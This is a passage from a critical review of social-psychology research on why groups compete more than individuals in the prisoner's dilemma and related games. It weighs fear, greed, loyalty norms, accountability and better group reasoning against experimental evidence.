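| **Group facing an individual** | 36 | 72% |
| **Group facing a group** | 22 | 44% |

Contrary to the prediction, individuals attacked groups no more often than they attacked other individuals, and groups attacked individuals far more often than they attacked other groups. Two groups facing each other were about as peaceful as two individuals. With 50 cases in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, but the results are hard to reconcile with a strong general fear of groups.

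The individuals also seem to have misjudged their situation. The groups they faced attacked 72 per cent of the time, so an individual would have averaged 212 yen by holding back and 292 by attacking, yet only a third of the individuals attacked. The groups made the opposite mistake, though a less costly one. Individuals attacked them 34 per cent of the time, so a group would have averaged 364 yen per member by holding back and 349 by attacking.

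Mifune and colleagues offer two explanations for the groups' behaviour but tested neither. Groups may have wrongly assumed that a lone opponent would panic and strike first. Or the unequal damage may have alarmed them, because an attack costs a group of three 1,200 yen in total and an individual only 400. But each member stood to lose the same 400 yen as a lone player, so the larger total should matter only to people who also worry about their teammates' losses.

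Defenders of the fear explanation can reasonably reply that people may distrust groups because they think groups are greedy, and greed gives nobody a reason to attack in this game. Someone who expects a group to grab the top payoff in the prisoner's dilemma need not expect it to pay 100 yen to hurt a stranger. If so, removing the opportunity for greed also removes the reason for fear, and two groups should behave much like two individuals, as they did. This reply keeps fear as part of the explanation but makes it depend on greed, or at least on a reputation for greed. It also doesn't explain why groups attacked individuals so often.

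Mifune and colleagues suggest instead that the discontinuity effect may not occur in games where the best choice depends on what the other side does, which is true of their game but not of the prisoner's dilemma. They cite Wolf and colleagues, who found more competition between groups in the prisoner's dilemma but not, on Mifune and colleagues' account, in Chicken and two other such games. The contrast is less clear than this account implies, because in Chicken the effect disappeared in the version where mutual competition was especially damaging. This suggests that groups hold back when competing becomes too damaging, which is easier to understand as restrained greed than as fear.

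### Do competitive groups expect worse treatment?

Wildschut and Insko asked students to rate their opponents before playing, using seven-point scales between opposed descriptions such as honest and dishonest. Higher scores meant more negative expectations, and 4 meant unsure. Across all conditions, group members scored 3.56 and individuals 3.31. The fear explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but even the group members leaned slightly towards thinking well of the other side, and most of them still competed.

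The results of the ordinary game, in which both sides had equal power, are harder to explain this way. Group members competed much more than individuals there, yet had marginally better expectations of their opponents (3.27 against 3.38). In the unequal games, group members expected clearly worse of their opponents than individuals did (3.62 against 3.29 on average), but the gap in competition was only about seven percentage points.

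These ratings were of character, and a person can think an opponent is honest and still expect him to take the higher payoff. The students also never met or talked to the other side, and a conversation in the central room may create suspicion that a written description does not. Even so, the result shows that groups can compete more without thinking worse of their opponents.

After choosing, the students also rated their reasons. The table gives simple averages of the ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, across the conditions of this experiment and of the Southampton experiment on accountability.

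| Reason for the choice | Accountability experiment: individuals | Accountability experiment: group members | Power experiment: individuals | Power experiment: group members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earning as much as possible** | 3.97 | 4.22 | 4.65 | 5.33 |
| **Earning more than the other side** | 2.37 | 2.93 | 3.78 | 4.72 |
| **Distrust** | 2.45 | 2.83 | 3.45 | 3.87 |
| **Equal earnings** | 5.78 | 5.36 | 3.98 | 3.69 |
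| **The highest joint earnings** | 5.98 | 5.36 | 4.31 | 4.01 |

Group members reported more distrust than individuals in both experiments, which supports the fear explanation. But the difference in the wish to come out ahead was larger each time. In the power experiment, it was about 0.9 points, compared with 0.4 for distrust.

Wildschut and Insko then estimated that this wish could account for the entire overall gap in competition, about 11 percentage points. They call the result tentative because they measured the wish to win and did not manipulate it. Students who had already circled the competitive choice may have decided afterwards that they must have wanted to win.

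Self-reports may understate rivalry relative to fear. "I did not trust them" is a more respectable reason for competing than "I wanted to beat them", so people who want to look good should exaggerate their fear and play down their rivalry. The difference in rivalry was larger despite this possible bias, which may strengthen the case for greed. This argument is suggestive at best, since some students may not be embarrassed about wanting to win a game for points.

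### Wanting more and wanting to win

Wildschut and Insko count a concern with winning as greed, which stretches the meaning of the word. In the narrower sense, greed is the wish to profit from an opponent's cooperation. A group that is greedy in this sense would let its opponent earn a lot if that increased its own earnings, while a group that wants to win would refuse. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, both kinds of group would compete.

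Social psychologists have long disagreed about which motive drives conflict between groups. Donald Campbell's realistic group conflict theory traces hostility to competition over things both groups want. Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory holds that people want their own group to compare well with others, even when nothing material is at stake. Insko, Schopler and colleagues (1992) considered the discontinuity effect using both theories in *Individual-Group Discontinuity from the Differing Perspectives of Campbell's Realistic Group Conflict Theory*.

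*Social categorization and group-motivated interindividual-intergroup discontinuity* (2013) reports two experiments that favour the wish to compare well as an explanation for defection. The experimenters assigned people to minimal groups, which are little more than labels, and drew their attention to these groups. This was enough to increase defection in the prisoner's dilemma, whether individuals or groups were playing.

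The second experiment used a game called mutual fate control, in which each side's choice determines only the other side's earnings, so harming an opponent improves only a player's relative position. The experimenters attributed the effect of the labels to players' stronger wish to increase the difference between their own earnings and those of opponents from the other group.

This is a problem for the view that greed comes mainly from shared self-interest, since a label gives a person neither supporters nor anonymity. It also helps explain why the wish to win is so prominent in the Southampton ratings. But people may act on this wish only when doing so costs them little. Harming the opponent costs nothing in mutual fate control. In the game that Simunovic and colleagues used, it cost 100 yen, and almost nobody attacked a helpless opponent. Those players were also individuals without group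 labels, so the comparison is loose.

### Prejudice or forecast

Whether people are right to distrust groups depends partly on what they expect groups to do. Expecting a group to compete more than an individual is accurate on average in the prisoner's dilemma, and apparently in ordinary life too. It would be unfair to call this expectation a prejudice for generalising about groups, since the generalisation is roughly correct.

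An accurate forecast can nevertheless help cause what it predicts. Two groups may each prefer to cooperate but expect the other to compete. Both then compete to protect themselves, which gives each group evidence that it was right. An observer would see two competitive groups with accurate forecasts, though neither wanted to exploit the other. Fear can therefore sustain competition without any greed at the time, but the groups need some initial reason to expect the worst. Some groups may have been greedy in the past, or people may be drawing on what they know from sport, business and war, where rivalry is normal.

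The preemptive strike game shows that such expectations can also be badly wrong. If people had simply learned to fear groups, the individuals in Kochi should have struck first, and in this case they would have been right to. People may hold a belief that is accurate for the prisoner's dilemma but doesn't help them in an unfamiliar game, or they may apply it only where they can see what a group would gain.

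Defenders of the fear and greed account can reasonably say that a single result need not show both motives. Wildschut and Insko describe several explanations, and an experiment in which groups compete without unusual distrust is evidence for greed rather than against the whole account. But an account with two motives, each with several possible sources, can explain almost any result after the fact. It is most convincing when its proponents predict where the effect should shrink or disappear, as Wildschut and colleagues did with their four conditions.

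A reversal of the effect is therefore a useful challenge to this view. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther had 202 people play one of two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, either alone or in groups of three that decided together. In the uncertain version, a player could pay to reduce the risk of a larger loss. The payment also reduced the other side's risk, and if both sides paid, neither faced any risk. In the certain version, each outcome was a fixed sum equal to the average result of the gamble.

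Groups were about 48 percentage points less likely than individuals to cooperate when outcomes were certain, but about 31 points more likely when outcomes were uncertain. Because the average payoffs were identical, the usual measures of the fear and greed incentives can't explain the reversal. Gong and colleagues use questionnaires and recorded discussions to argue that uncertainty weakened both fear and greed and made competitive members less able to persuade the others.

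But most of the reversal came from the individuals. Uncertainty lowered their cooperation rate by about 55 points and raised that of groups by about 24. Less fear and greed within groups might explain why the groups cooperated more, but not why people playing alone cooperated so much less.

Gong and colleagues add that group members want to avoid guilt and blame when their decision affects other people, and that they feel pressure to conform. This seems to contradict the idea that people compete in groups because a group lets them escape blame. Both can be true if the blame comes from different people. A member can avoid the opponent's blame because the decision was joint, but he can't avoid blame from two teammates who heard him argue against paying for protection and then lost money with him.

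## The view that people feel a duty to favour their own group

Some researchers believe that groups compete partly because their members feel obliged to favour their own group. On this account, people follow a moral code of fairness and returning good treatment when they deal with each other as individuals, but a code of loyalty when they act for a group. A person could then compete without fearing the other side or wanting the money, simply because cooperating would let the group down. A member who fears his teammates' blame may only want to avoid an argument, but he may also think they would be right to blame him.

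### One code for individuals, another for groups

Cohen, Montoya and Insko (2006), in *Group Morality and Intergroup Relations*, call the second code group morality. It rests on the in-group-favouring norm, the felt obligation to do what is best for one's own group however much outsiders suffer. The idea appears as early as Plato's *Republic*, where Polemarchus argues that justice means doing good to friends and evil to enemies. Cohen and colleagues also cite the writer Matt Ridley, who argued that Joshua was not a hypocrite when he killed twelve thousand heathens and then carved "Thou shalt not kill" in stone. On this reading, the commandment protected only his own people.

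Researchers disagree about how harsh the norm is toward other groups. According to *A Model for Understanding Positive Intergroup Relations Using the In-Group-Favoring Norm* (Montoya and Pinter, 2016), Tajfel proposed in 1970 that people learn both to favour their own group and to discriminate against others. Wildschut, Insko and Gaertner later defined the norm more mildly, as considering one's own group's interests before those of other groups. The two versions are hard to tell apart in the prisoner's dilemma, where the choice that helps one side also hurts the other.

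Caring about teammates would not by itself make people more competitive. With Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, a side that competes gains 70 points and the other side loses 100. Suppose someone playing alone values each of his opponent's points at a fraction *a* of one of his own. He competes if 70 is greater than 100*a*, that is, if *a* is below 0.7. Now suppose he is in a group of three facing another three, with the same payoffs for each person, and values his teammates' points as much as his own. If his group competes, it gains 210 points and the other group loses 300, so he still competes only if *a* is below 0.7.

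If he cared no more about his teammates than about the outsiders, the threshold would fall to about 0.44, and he should cooperate more readily in a group than alone. So on this simple model, if people put no one ahead of themselves, groups compete more than individuals only when their members value outsiders less than they would value a single stranger. A change of moral code could make them value outsiders less.

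Cohen and colleagues looked for such a code in records of 186 mostly preindustrial societies, which ethnographers had usually observed between 1850 and 1950. Many records were incomplete, so each comparison covers fewer than 186 societies. On a scale from 1 (disapproved) to 4 (valued), attitudes to violence averaged 3.37 for violence against members of other societies and 1.37 for violence within the local community. The difference was larger in societies whose members were more loyal to the community. Of the 50 societies with high or especially high loyalty, 33 valued and enjoyed war against outsiders, compared with 6 of the 19 with low or moderate loyalty.

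These records show that many societies have approved of harming outsiders while condemning the same harm to their own members, but they are much weaker evidence about causes. War may make people loyal, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and loyalty explained only 8 per cent of the variation in how much societies valued war. The records also compare violence inside a community with violence outside it, not individuals with groups.

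### Answering to one's own side

Accountability, the expectation of having to explain a choice to one's own side, offers a more direct test. Teammates can approve or disapprove of a member's choice only if they learn what it was. If they expect loyalty, members should compete more when they know they will have to explain their choice. Individuals owe each other fairness instead, so accountability should not make them more competitive and might make them less so. Fear and greed give less reason to expect this pattern, because a later talk with one's own side changes neither the payoffs nor the opponent.

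Wildschut, Insko and Gaertner tested the prediction for groups in 2002. According to Cohen and colleagues, participants played one round of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of five, supposedly against another group of five, and believed that a majority vote would decide each group's choice. (Montoya and Pinter say the groups had three people.) Some participants expected to discuss their votes with their own group afterwards, while others expected their votes to stay private. Those who expected a discussion competed more and said they cared more about earning as much as possible for the group.

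This result fits a loyalty norm, and Pinter and colleagues later found that accountable leaders also competed more than individuals. But the 2002 experiment included no individuals playing for themselves, so perhaps anyone competes more when they have to justify their choice to others. The psychologist Dale Miller has argued that people in individualistic countries think others expect them to pursue their own interests, so a person who gave up money might feel foolish explaining why.

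*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, by Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, reports the Southampton video-link experiment, which was designed to make the missing comparison. Each of the 236 women who took part made one choice. In half the conditions, which were public, participants expected to meet the two other people on their side of the room afterwards and discuss what they had all decided. In the private conditions, they expected to leave separately and remain anonymous. The table shows the percentage of competitive choices.

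| | Individuals | Group members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | 14 | 50 | 36 |
| **Private** | 17 | 26 | 9 |

Accountability raised competition among group members by 24 percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011), but made almost no difference among individuals. The gap between groups and individuals was therefore four times as large when participants expected to discuss their choices as when their choices were private. The gap in private was 9 points, which is small enough to be chance.

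The results for individuals support only part of the theory. If individuals feel bound to be fair, and accountability strengthens whatever norm applies, then accountable individuals should have competed less. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart suggest that a norm of fairness and a norm of self-interest may have cancelled each other out. A simpler possibility is that too few individuals were competing for accountability to lower the number much further. They had just spent a minute talking to their opponents, and only 17 per cent competed in private.

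The experimenters also concede that the prospect of a discussion may have mattered less to individuals than to group members. Both expected to face two people, but only group members expected to share their earnings with those people, so only a group member's cooperation reduced what the two would take home. The experiment is therefore better evidence about accountability to people with a stake in the result than about accountability in general.

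### What members thought their side wanted

To find out whether a norm explained these choices, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart asked participants which choice they thought the other two people on their side had wanted them to make. They scored "cooperate" as 0 and "compete" as 1. Group members averaged 0.55 in public and 0.50 in private, compared with 0.14 and 0.22 for individuals.

Belonging to a group thus went with a much stronger belief that one's own side wanted competition, whether or not the choice was public. Accountability mattered when people decided whether to act on that belief. In the public conditions, participants who thought their side wanted them to compete were about 53 percentage points more likely to do so than those who thought it wanted cooperation. In private, the difference was 19 points and could have been due to chance.

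Multiplying the two steps gives an estimate of how much of the gap this belief explains. On average, group members scored about 0.34 higher than individuals on what their side wanted. In public, 0.34 × 53 gives about 18 percentage points, or half of the 36-point gap. In private, 0.34 × 19 gives about 6 points, which is not clearly different from zero. Psychologists call this a mediation analysis because the belief is supposed to carry the effect of group membership to the choice.

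Participants may have misjudged their teammates. When asked how many of the other two had competed, private group members guessed an average of 1.14, or 57 per cent, although only 26 per cent of them actually did. Individuals also overestimated, guessing about 40 per cent when the true figure was around 15. People in groups may therefore feel pressure from teammates who are less competitive than they suppose.

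However, people do not always want their teammates to choose as they do themselves. Someone who cooperates because she feels bad about exploiting a stranger may still be glad to share the money when a teammate competes. The experimenters did not ask participants what they wanted their teammates to choose, so the results can't show whether group members were wrong about what their teammates wanted.

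The mediation analysis is the weakest part of the experiment. Participants reported their beliefs only after choosing, and may have fitted them to the choice. The evidence that accountability strengthened the link between belief and choice barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). When the experimenters also controlled for fear, the wish to win and three other possible causes, the belief explained only about 8 points of the public gap, and that estimate was uncertain. They attribute the drop to overlap between the measures. That is reasonable, but the overlap also makes it hard to know whether the belief caused the gap.

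### How firm the central result is

The main finding, that accountability widens the gap between groups and individuals, had a p-value of 0.041. The experimenters averaged the choices of the two opponents in each pair, because people who have just talked to each other do not choose independently. They then treated these averages, which could be 0, 0.5 or 1, as an ordinary numerical score. An alternative analysis, reported in a footnote, treated each choice as a yes-or-no outcome, accounted for the pairing separately, and gave a p-value of 0.085.

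The alternative fits the data at least as well, so the result is only suggestive. The direction of the result is the same either way. In public, the odds of competing were about six times as high for group members as for individuals, and in private they were less than twice as high. But the experiment was too small to estimate this difference precisely. The published statistics also imply 137 pairs, although 236 people would make only 118, and the mismatch is unexplained.

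All the participants were female undergraduates at one British university. The experimenters recruited only women to avoid mixing the sexes within sessions, and because women outnumbered men in their volunteer pool by about eight to one. They knew of no systematic evidence that accountability affects men differently, but they couldn't test this without male participants. The more basic finding, that accountable group members compete more than unaccountable ones, is better supported because it had already appeared in the 2002 experiment, which used a different procedure.

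### Duty or prudence

Even if the result is real, it may not be evidence of a norm. A person who affects other people's earnings and will soon have to face them has a practical reason to look after their interests, since they may thank her for it or complain if she doesn't. She can compete for that reason while believing that cooperation was the decent choice.

Wildschut, van Horen and Hart raise this objection themselves and reply that norms often grow out of prudence. They borrow an example from the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, in which a wife prefers to go dancing at weekends and her husband prefers the cinema. The couple agree to take turns because it is sensible, but after a while taking turns becomes an obligation. If the husband then insisted on the cinema two weeks running, his wife would feel wronged as well as disappointed. The experimenters conclude that rational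 behaviour and norms can become hard to separate.

This is a good account of where norms come from, but it does not answer the objection. Duty and prudence can have the same origin and still lead to different behaviour when no one is watching. The couple's rule has become a duty if the husband would feel bound by it even when his wife could never find out he had broken it. In the experiment, group members who expected to remain anonymous competed only slightly more than individuals. On its face, this result favours prudence, or at least a wish for approval, over a duty that people feel even when unobserved.

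Montoya and Pinter would not see this as much of a problem, because they think people follow the norm largely to be accepted as good group members. They cite research in which people's self-esteem depended on acceptance by their own group. In their version, the norm is mainly what members expect others to approve of, and a person may follow it without agreeing with it. This account fits the evidence better than a strict moral duty does, but it gives up part of the original claim, that people who exploit outsiders often think they are doing the right thing.

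### Guilt-prone people

Research on guilt gives better support to the moral version. Guilt-prone people feel bad about breaking a rule even if nobody punishes them. If the two moral codes exist, these people should be unusually cooperative as individuals and unusually competitive on behalf of a group. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Ketelaar and Au in which guilt led individuals to cooperate. They also describe a 2006 study by Wildschut and Insko in which guilt-prone group members competed more when their choices were public than when they were private.

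Cohen and colleagues then ran an experiment with 66 students, whom they divided into groups of three, supposedly by taste in art. Each student sat alone and voted on the group's choice in a single round with four options. Each step from the most cooperative option to the most competitive added 15 cents to the group's earnings and took 35 cents from the other side. Before voting, some students spent a minute imagining how their teammates would feel about the decision, while others tried to stay objective and detached.

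Imagining the teammates' feelings had no clear effect overall, but students who were prone to guilt voted more competitively after doing so than after taking the detached view. They also reported more interest in their own group's earnings and less in the two groups' combined earnings. There was no clear difference in distrust, although the experiment measured distrust poorly.

Nothing in the instructions led students to expect a discussion of their individual votes, so prudence is a less convincing explanation here. But sympathy, rather than a moral rule, may explain the result. The exercise directed attention to the feelings of two teammates and left out the three opponents. Guilt-prone students also wrote more about their teammates' feelings, so they may have sympathised with the people they had just been thinking about. Researchers could test this by asking some students to imagine the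 opponents' feelings as well. If guilt-prone members feel loyalty as a duty, they should still put their own group first.

The sample was also small, with about 30 students in one condition and 36 in the other. *Prosociality in the economic dictator game is associated with less parochialism* (2020) links generosity when dividing money to less favouritism and more willingness to vote for compromise between groups, which is a reason not to conclude that kind people are generally the most hostile to outsiders. Generosity and proneness to guilt are different traits, and a person can be anxious about letting friends down without caring much about strangers.

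### Confusing the group's interest with one's own

People may also serve a group because they mistakenly think doing so benefits them. Baron (2001), in *Confusion of Group Interest and Self-Interest in Parochial Cooperation*, calls this the self-interest illusion. He studied cases in which people make a personal sacrifice that helps their group but harms outsiders enough to cancel the group's gain.

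Bornstein and Ben-Yossef's team game shows how the mistake can arise. Contributing costs a player 2 shekels but gains his team 4. He may reason that because his team comes out ahead, he must too. Once the opponents' losses are counted, the six players together are 5 shekels worse off.

Baron ran two experiments over the internet. In one, people were more willing to cooperate for their group when its gain was the outsiders' loss, and this greater willingness was related to the illusion. In the other, requiring participants to calculate all the gains and losses reduced both the illusion and the sacrifices, which suggests that the illusion partly caused the sacrifices. Baron adds in a later chapter, *Parochialism as a result of cognitive biases* (2012), that people are especially prone to favour their group when outsiders suffer through an omission rather than an action.

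The illusion explains less in the standard discontinuity experiments, because there the group's interest and the member's interest coincide. A member who competes in the prisoner's dilemma raises his own share as well as his teammates', and he can see that without any illusion or sense of duty. Baron's work is more relevant when serving the group harms the person who does it. For example, an employee who takes on a damaging fight for a firm that will never reward her may call this loyalty when she has not worked out who benefits.

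### When accountability leads to cooperation

If accountability makes people do what their group wants, it should also make them cooperate when they think the group wants cooperation. Montoya and Pinter cite a 1984 experiment by Ben-Yoav and Pruitt in which representatives who had to answer to their groups were more cooperative than others when cooperation seemed to benefit the group, and less cooperative when it did not. Montoya and Pinter therefore see the norm as a possible source of good relations between groups, if members can see what their own side would gain.

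A reluctance to hurt outsiders may also limit the norm. *Helping the ingroup versus harming the outgroup* describes this reluctance as well established in experiments with artificial and natural groups, and *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups* (2018) reports the result stated in its title. Such results favour the milder definition of the norm, in which one's own group comes first but outsiders still count. They fit less well with the Southampton ratings, in which group members clearly differed from individuals in wanting to earn more than the other side but not in wanting to earn as much as possible. Loyalty alone should have increased the wish to earn as much as possible.

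Personal values also seem to affect what people think their group expects. In 1999, Michele Gelfand and Anu Realo studied bargaining between group representatives. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* reports their finding that accountability increased competition between representatives with weakly collectivist values but increased cooperation between those with strongly collectivist values. Collectivists care more about their groups, so if people simply followed a rule of favouring their own side at others' expense, the opposite would be expected.

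One explanation is that collectivists expect their groups to value good relations with others, so being accountable makes them seek agreement. Another is that cooperation was better for their own side. Gelfand and Realo's bargaining tasks included issues on which both parties could gain by making the right trades, and a loyal representative should look for such trades. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earns one's own side less in the current round than competing would, so the result may not apply there.

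Takemura and Yuki's Japanese experiment gives some reason for caution. Members had to reach a consensus, which made it hard to hide their views from one another, yet the groups competed about as often as American ones. But a student's nationality is a poor guide to their values, and Takemura and Yuki did not compare accountable members with unaccountable ones. A better test would measure people's values first, then have them play the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of a group, with their choices either public or private.

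## The view that groups understand the incentives better

Some researchers think that groups compete more than individuals because they understand the game better. On this account, the difference reflects reasoning rather than hostility, fear of the other side or a duty to one's own. With Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, a side that competes earns 70 points more whatever the other side does. A person deciding alone may compare only the two outcomes in which both sides choose alike, 105 points each for cooperating and 75 each for competing, and conclude that cooperating is the sensible choice. Three people who talk it over are more likely to include someone who sees that competing always earns more and explains this to the others.

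In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, a review of experiments on group decisions, the economists Charness and Sutter (2012) concluded that groups choose more as game theory predicts than individuals do, and that biases, cognitive limitations and social considerations influence individuals more. This conclusion combines two claims, that groups make fewer mistakes and that they care less about what happens to others. Either would make a group compete more in the prisoner's dilemma, so evidence that groups reason better has to come from games in which researchers can distinguish the two.

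### How groups play other games

Generosity plays little part in the guessing game, which makes it a good test of how well players understand the incentives. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. A player who expects random numbers, averaging 50, should pick 33. If everybody reasons that way, 22 is a better choice, and the same argument continues down to zero. *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) describes experiments in which groups and individuals played four rounds. Groups picked lower numbers than individuals in every round after the first, and they earned more when the two played each other.

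In the first round of the guessing game, however, groups and individuals chose alike. Groups then learned faster from what others had done. This is a problem for the view that groups understand the incentives better, because the discontinuity effect appears in experiments with only one round. Groups may need no practice at the prisoner's dilemma, since it is easier to work out than the guessing game, but individuals should then be able to work it out without much help too.

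Teams also do well when they must consider an opponent's point of view. In a signalling game, one player knows something that the other tries to infer from the first player's actions. Cooper and Kagel (2004), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, found that two-person teams consistently played such games more strategically than individuals did. The difference was most striking after the experimenters changed the payoffs so that a different strategy became the right one. Individuals then played less strategically than people who had never seen the game, whereas teams could apply what they had learned.

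Bargaining games are harder to interpret. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other side refuses. *Suggested further reading*, a list that Charness and Sutter compiled to accompany their review, reports that three-person groups in an experiment by Bornstein and Yaniv demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves than individuals did. Individuals typically offer about 40 per cent, so this would mean offering about 30. If the other side always accepts 40, a proposer who wants the most money should offer 30 only when the chance of acceptance is above 86 per cent, because 60 ÷ 70 is about 0.86. Responders often refuse offers below 30, so the groups were demanding close to the most that people will accept. They may have done so because they calculated well or because they were greedy.

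The trust game separates the two motives better. The first player sends some money, the experimenter triples it, and the second player returns as much or as little as he likes. According to Kugler and colleagues, second players typically return about 95 per cent of the original amount, so a first player who sends £10 gets back about £9.50 and would do slightly better by sending less. To know this, he has to predict what the second player will return, whereas the second player can see without predicting anything that returning money leaves him with less.

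If groups differ from individuals because they reason better, they should differ mainly in how much they send in the first role. Charness and Sutter describe two experiments with conflicting results. Cox (2002) found no significant difference in the amounts sent, but groups returned significantly less, which looks more like selfishness than better reasoning. Kugler, Bornstein, Kocher and Sutter (2007) found that groups sent significantly less and returned only slightly less. This is consistent with groups reasoning better, but also with groups being less trusting, because groups in that experiment expected smaller returns than individuals did.

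### When one member can convince the rest

Psychologists who study group problem-solving have a standard, called "truth wins", for how much a discussion should help. It applies to problems with a highly demonstrable answer, meaning one that people recognise as correct once somebody points it out. If one member finds the answer, the others should accept it, so the group should do as well as its best member.

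*Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (Conversable Economist, 2012), written by an editor of the journal that published Charness and Sutter's review, describes a well-known example. People read that Linda is outspoken and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In early research, 85 per cent of individuals got this wrong. Groups of two or three make the mistake less often.

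If each person has a chance *p* of finding the answer alone, the chance that a group of *n* people includes at least one who finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 15 per cent, truth wins predicts that 28 per cent of pairs and 39 per cent of three-person groups will get the Linda problem right. Some teams reach this standard. *Effort and Performance* reports that when members could interact and shared the outcome, groups did as well as their best member would have done alone, and better than groups that couldn't communicate. Cooper and Kagel's two-person teams beat the standard in the more difficult signalling games, so their members must have worked out some things together that neither would have found alone.

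By coincidence, 15 per cent is also the average rate at which Americans competed when they played the prisoner's dilemma as individuals. If these were the people who had understood the table, and any one of them could have convinced two teammates, three-person groups would compete 39 per cent of the time. Groups actually competed 51 per cent of the time on average, so the truth-wins rule would explain 24 points of the 36-percentage-point gap between individuals and groups. Takemura and Yuki's Japanese students competed in 26 per cent of their individual choices. For them, the same calculation predicts a rate of 59 per cent for groups, more than the 50 per cent that Takemura and Yuki observed.

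These predictions are close enough to take seriously, but they assume that a single competitive member always wins the argument. Morgan and Tindale (2002), in *Group vs Individual Performance in Mixed-Motive Situations*, provide a way to check this assumption. Their participants reached an agreement with the other side in a bargaining task, then chose whether to keep or break it, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. According to Kugler and colleagues, a single member who wanted to compete led the group to compete in more than half of cases.

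If competing were the correct choice and groups always adopted the correct choice when one member favored it, a lone member who wanted to compete would always prevail, whereas he never would if groups simply followed the majority. The argument for competing seems to persuade people often, but less reliably than a proof would.

Supporters of the understanding view can easily explain the lone member's influence. A member who wants to compete can use the payoff table to show the others that competing pays more whatever the other side does. A member who wants to cooperate has to argue that the other side will keep its word, which the group can't check.

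Loyalty explains equally well why a cooperative majority would give way to one member who wants to compete. That member is proposing that the whole group earn more, while a member who wants to cooperate is asking teammates to give up money for strangers. Even if all three understood the payoff table from the start, the majority might yield because they felt they had no right to refuse.

One way to separate these explanations is to have the members play again, alone and for their own money. People who learned something in the discussion should keep competing, while those who went along with the group out of loyalty should return to cooperating. Kugler and colleagues describe an ultimatum experiment by Robert and Carnevale that did this. Groups made lower offers than individuals, and members' offers stayed low when they played again alone.

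The dictator game gives a reason to doubt that this is learning. The recipient has to accept the split, so there is no opponent to predict and nothing to work out. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter nevertheless found that three-person groups gave away almost 40 per cent less than individuals did, and Charness and Sutter report that people who had been in such groups gave less when they later decided alone. These people can't have learned how the game works, but they may have learned that others found it acceptable to keep the money, which would also make them less generous afterwards.

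Discussion doesn't always favour the more selfish member either. When Cason and Mui had pairs play the dictator game, they gave about as much as individuals, and the more generous member of each pair had more influence. Luhan and colleagues thought the result might differ from theirs because the groups were smaller and the procedure made participants easy to identify. If so, the persuasiveness of a selfish argument depends on whether participants can be identified as well as on whether the argument is correct.

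### More competition without discussion

The simplest objection is that groups can compete more than individuals even when their members never talk. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, group members who expected to answer to their own side competed far more than individuals did, though nobody conferred with teammates before choosing. The experimenters also checked that each participant understood the game and corrected any wrong answers. A participant might know all four payoffs without noticing that competing always earns more, so the check does not rule out differences in reasoning, but group discussion could not have caused any such differences in this experiment.

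Krueger proposed a different explanation in 2007 that avoids this objection. People tend to expect others to behave as they do, especially members of their own group. Suppose a player thinks there is a chance *m* that his opponent will make the same choice. With Cooper and Kagel's payoffs, he then expects 5 + 100*m* points from cooperating and 175 − 100*m* from competing, so cooperating looks better only if *m* is above 0.85. Two students who meet as individuals might each be that confident that the other will choose the same way. They may be less confident than that if they belong to different groups, and would then compete even without any discussion.

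Wildschut and Insko objected that Krueger had confused the discontinuity effect with the separate finding that conflict between groups increases cooperation within them. This objection concerns his evidence more than his idea. People might well see an opposing group as less like themselves than an opposing individual, and researchers could test this by asking players, before they choose, what they expect the other side to do.

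The understanding view fits the evidence about opponents better than the fear explanation does. If groups compete because they discuss the game, being in a group should matter more than facing one. Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, tested both effects and found some support for each, but stronger evidence for the effect of being in a group. Kugler and colleagues add that Morgan and Tindale's participants did not seem to care whether they faced a group or an individual. The greed explanation predicts the same pattern, however, because greed also depends on having teammates.

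Auctions can separate competitiveness from reasoning, because a bidder who is too eager to win pays more than the prize is worth. If groups reasoned better, they should overbid less. According to Charness and Sutter, Cox and Hayne found no significant difference between groups and individuals overall, but winning groups overbid significantly more than winning individuals in one of the four treatments. Casari, Zhang and Jackson found that groups bid better than individuals in a company takeover game. The auction results therefore don't support the view that groups generally reason better, or the view that they are generally more eager to win.

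Another approach is to use games in which competing does not always pay more. In Chicken, a player does best to compete if the other side cooperates and to cooperate if the other side competes, so greed is a reason to compete and fear is a reason not to. In the stag hunt, a player does best to match the other side, and only fear is a reason to compete. If groups still compete more than individuals in these games, it can't be because they have noticed that competing always pays. Kugler and colleagues describe a working paper by Garza, Becker and Kugler in which groups did compete more in both games, though the difference was larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where fear and greed are both reasons to compete.

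That is good evidence for fear and greed if it holds up, but results from other experiments conflict with it. Wolf and colleagues did not find the effect in every version of Chicken. In six games that reward coordination, Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter found that teams coordinated much more efficiently than individuals and earned more.

### Whether competing is the right answer

A clever member could just as well discover that both sides would earn more if both cooperated, although the argument so far has been about members who discover that they should compete. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Tim Hopthrow studied discussions in which people concluded that cooperating was better for both sides.

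In his experiments, the members of a six-person group faced a dilemma with one another, not with another group. In one set of payoffs, taken from an earlier article, Hopthrow et al. (2005), an individual always earns more by defecting, but each member earns 209 points if all six cooperate and 200 if nobody does. A person who cooperates alone gets 194 while the other five get 204.

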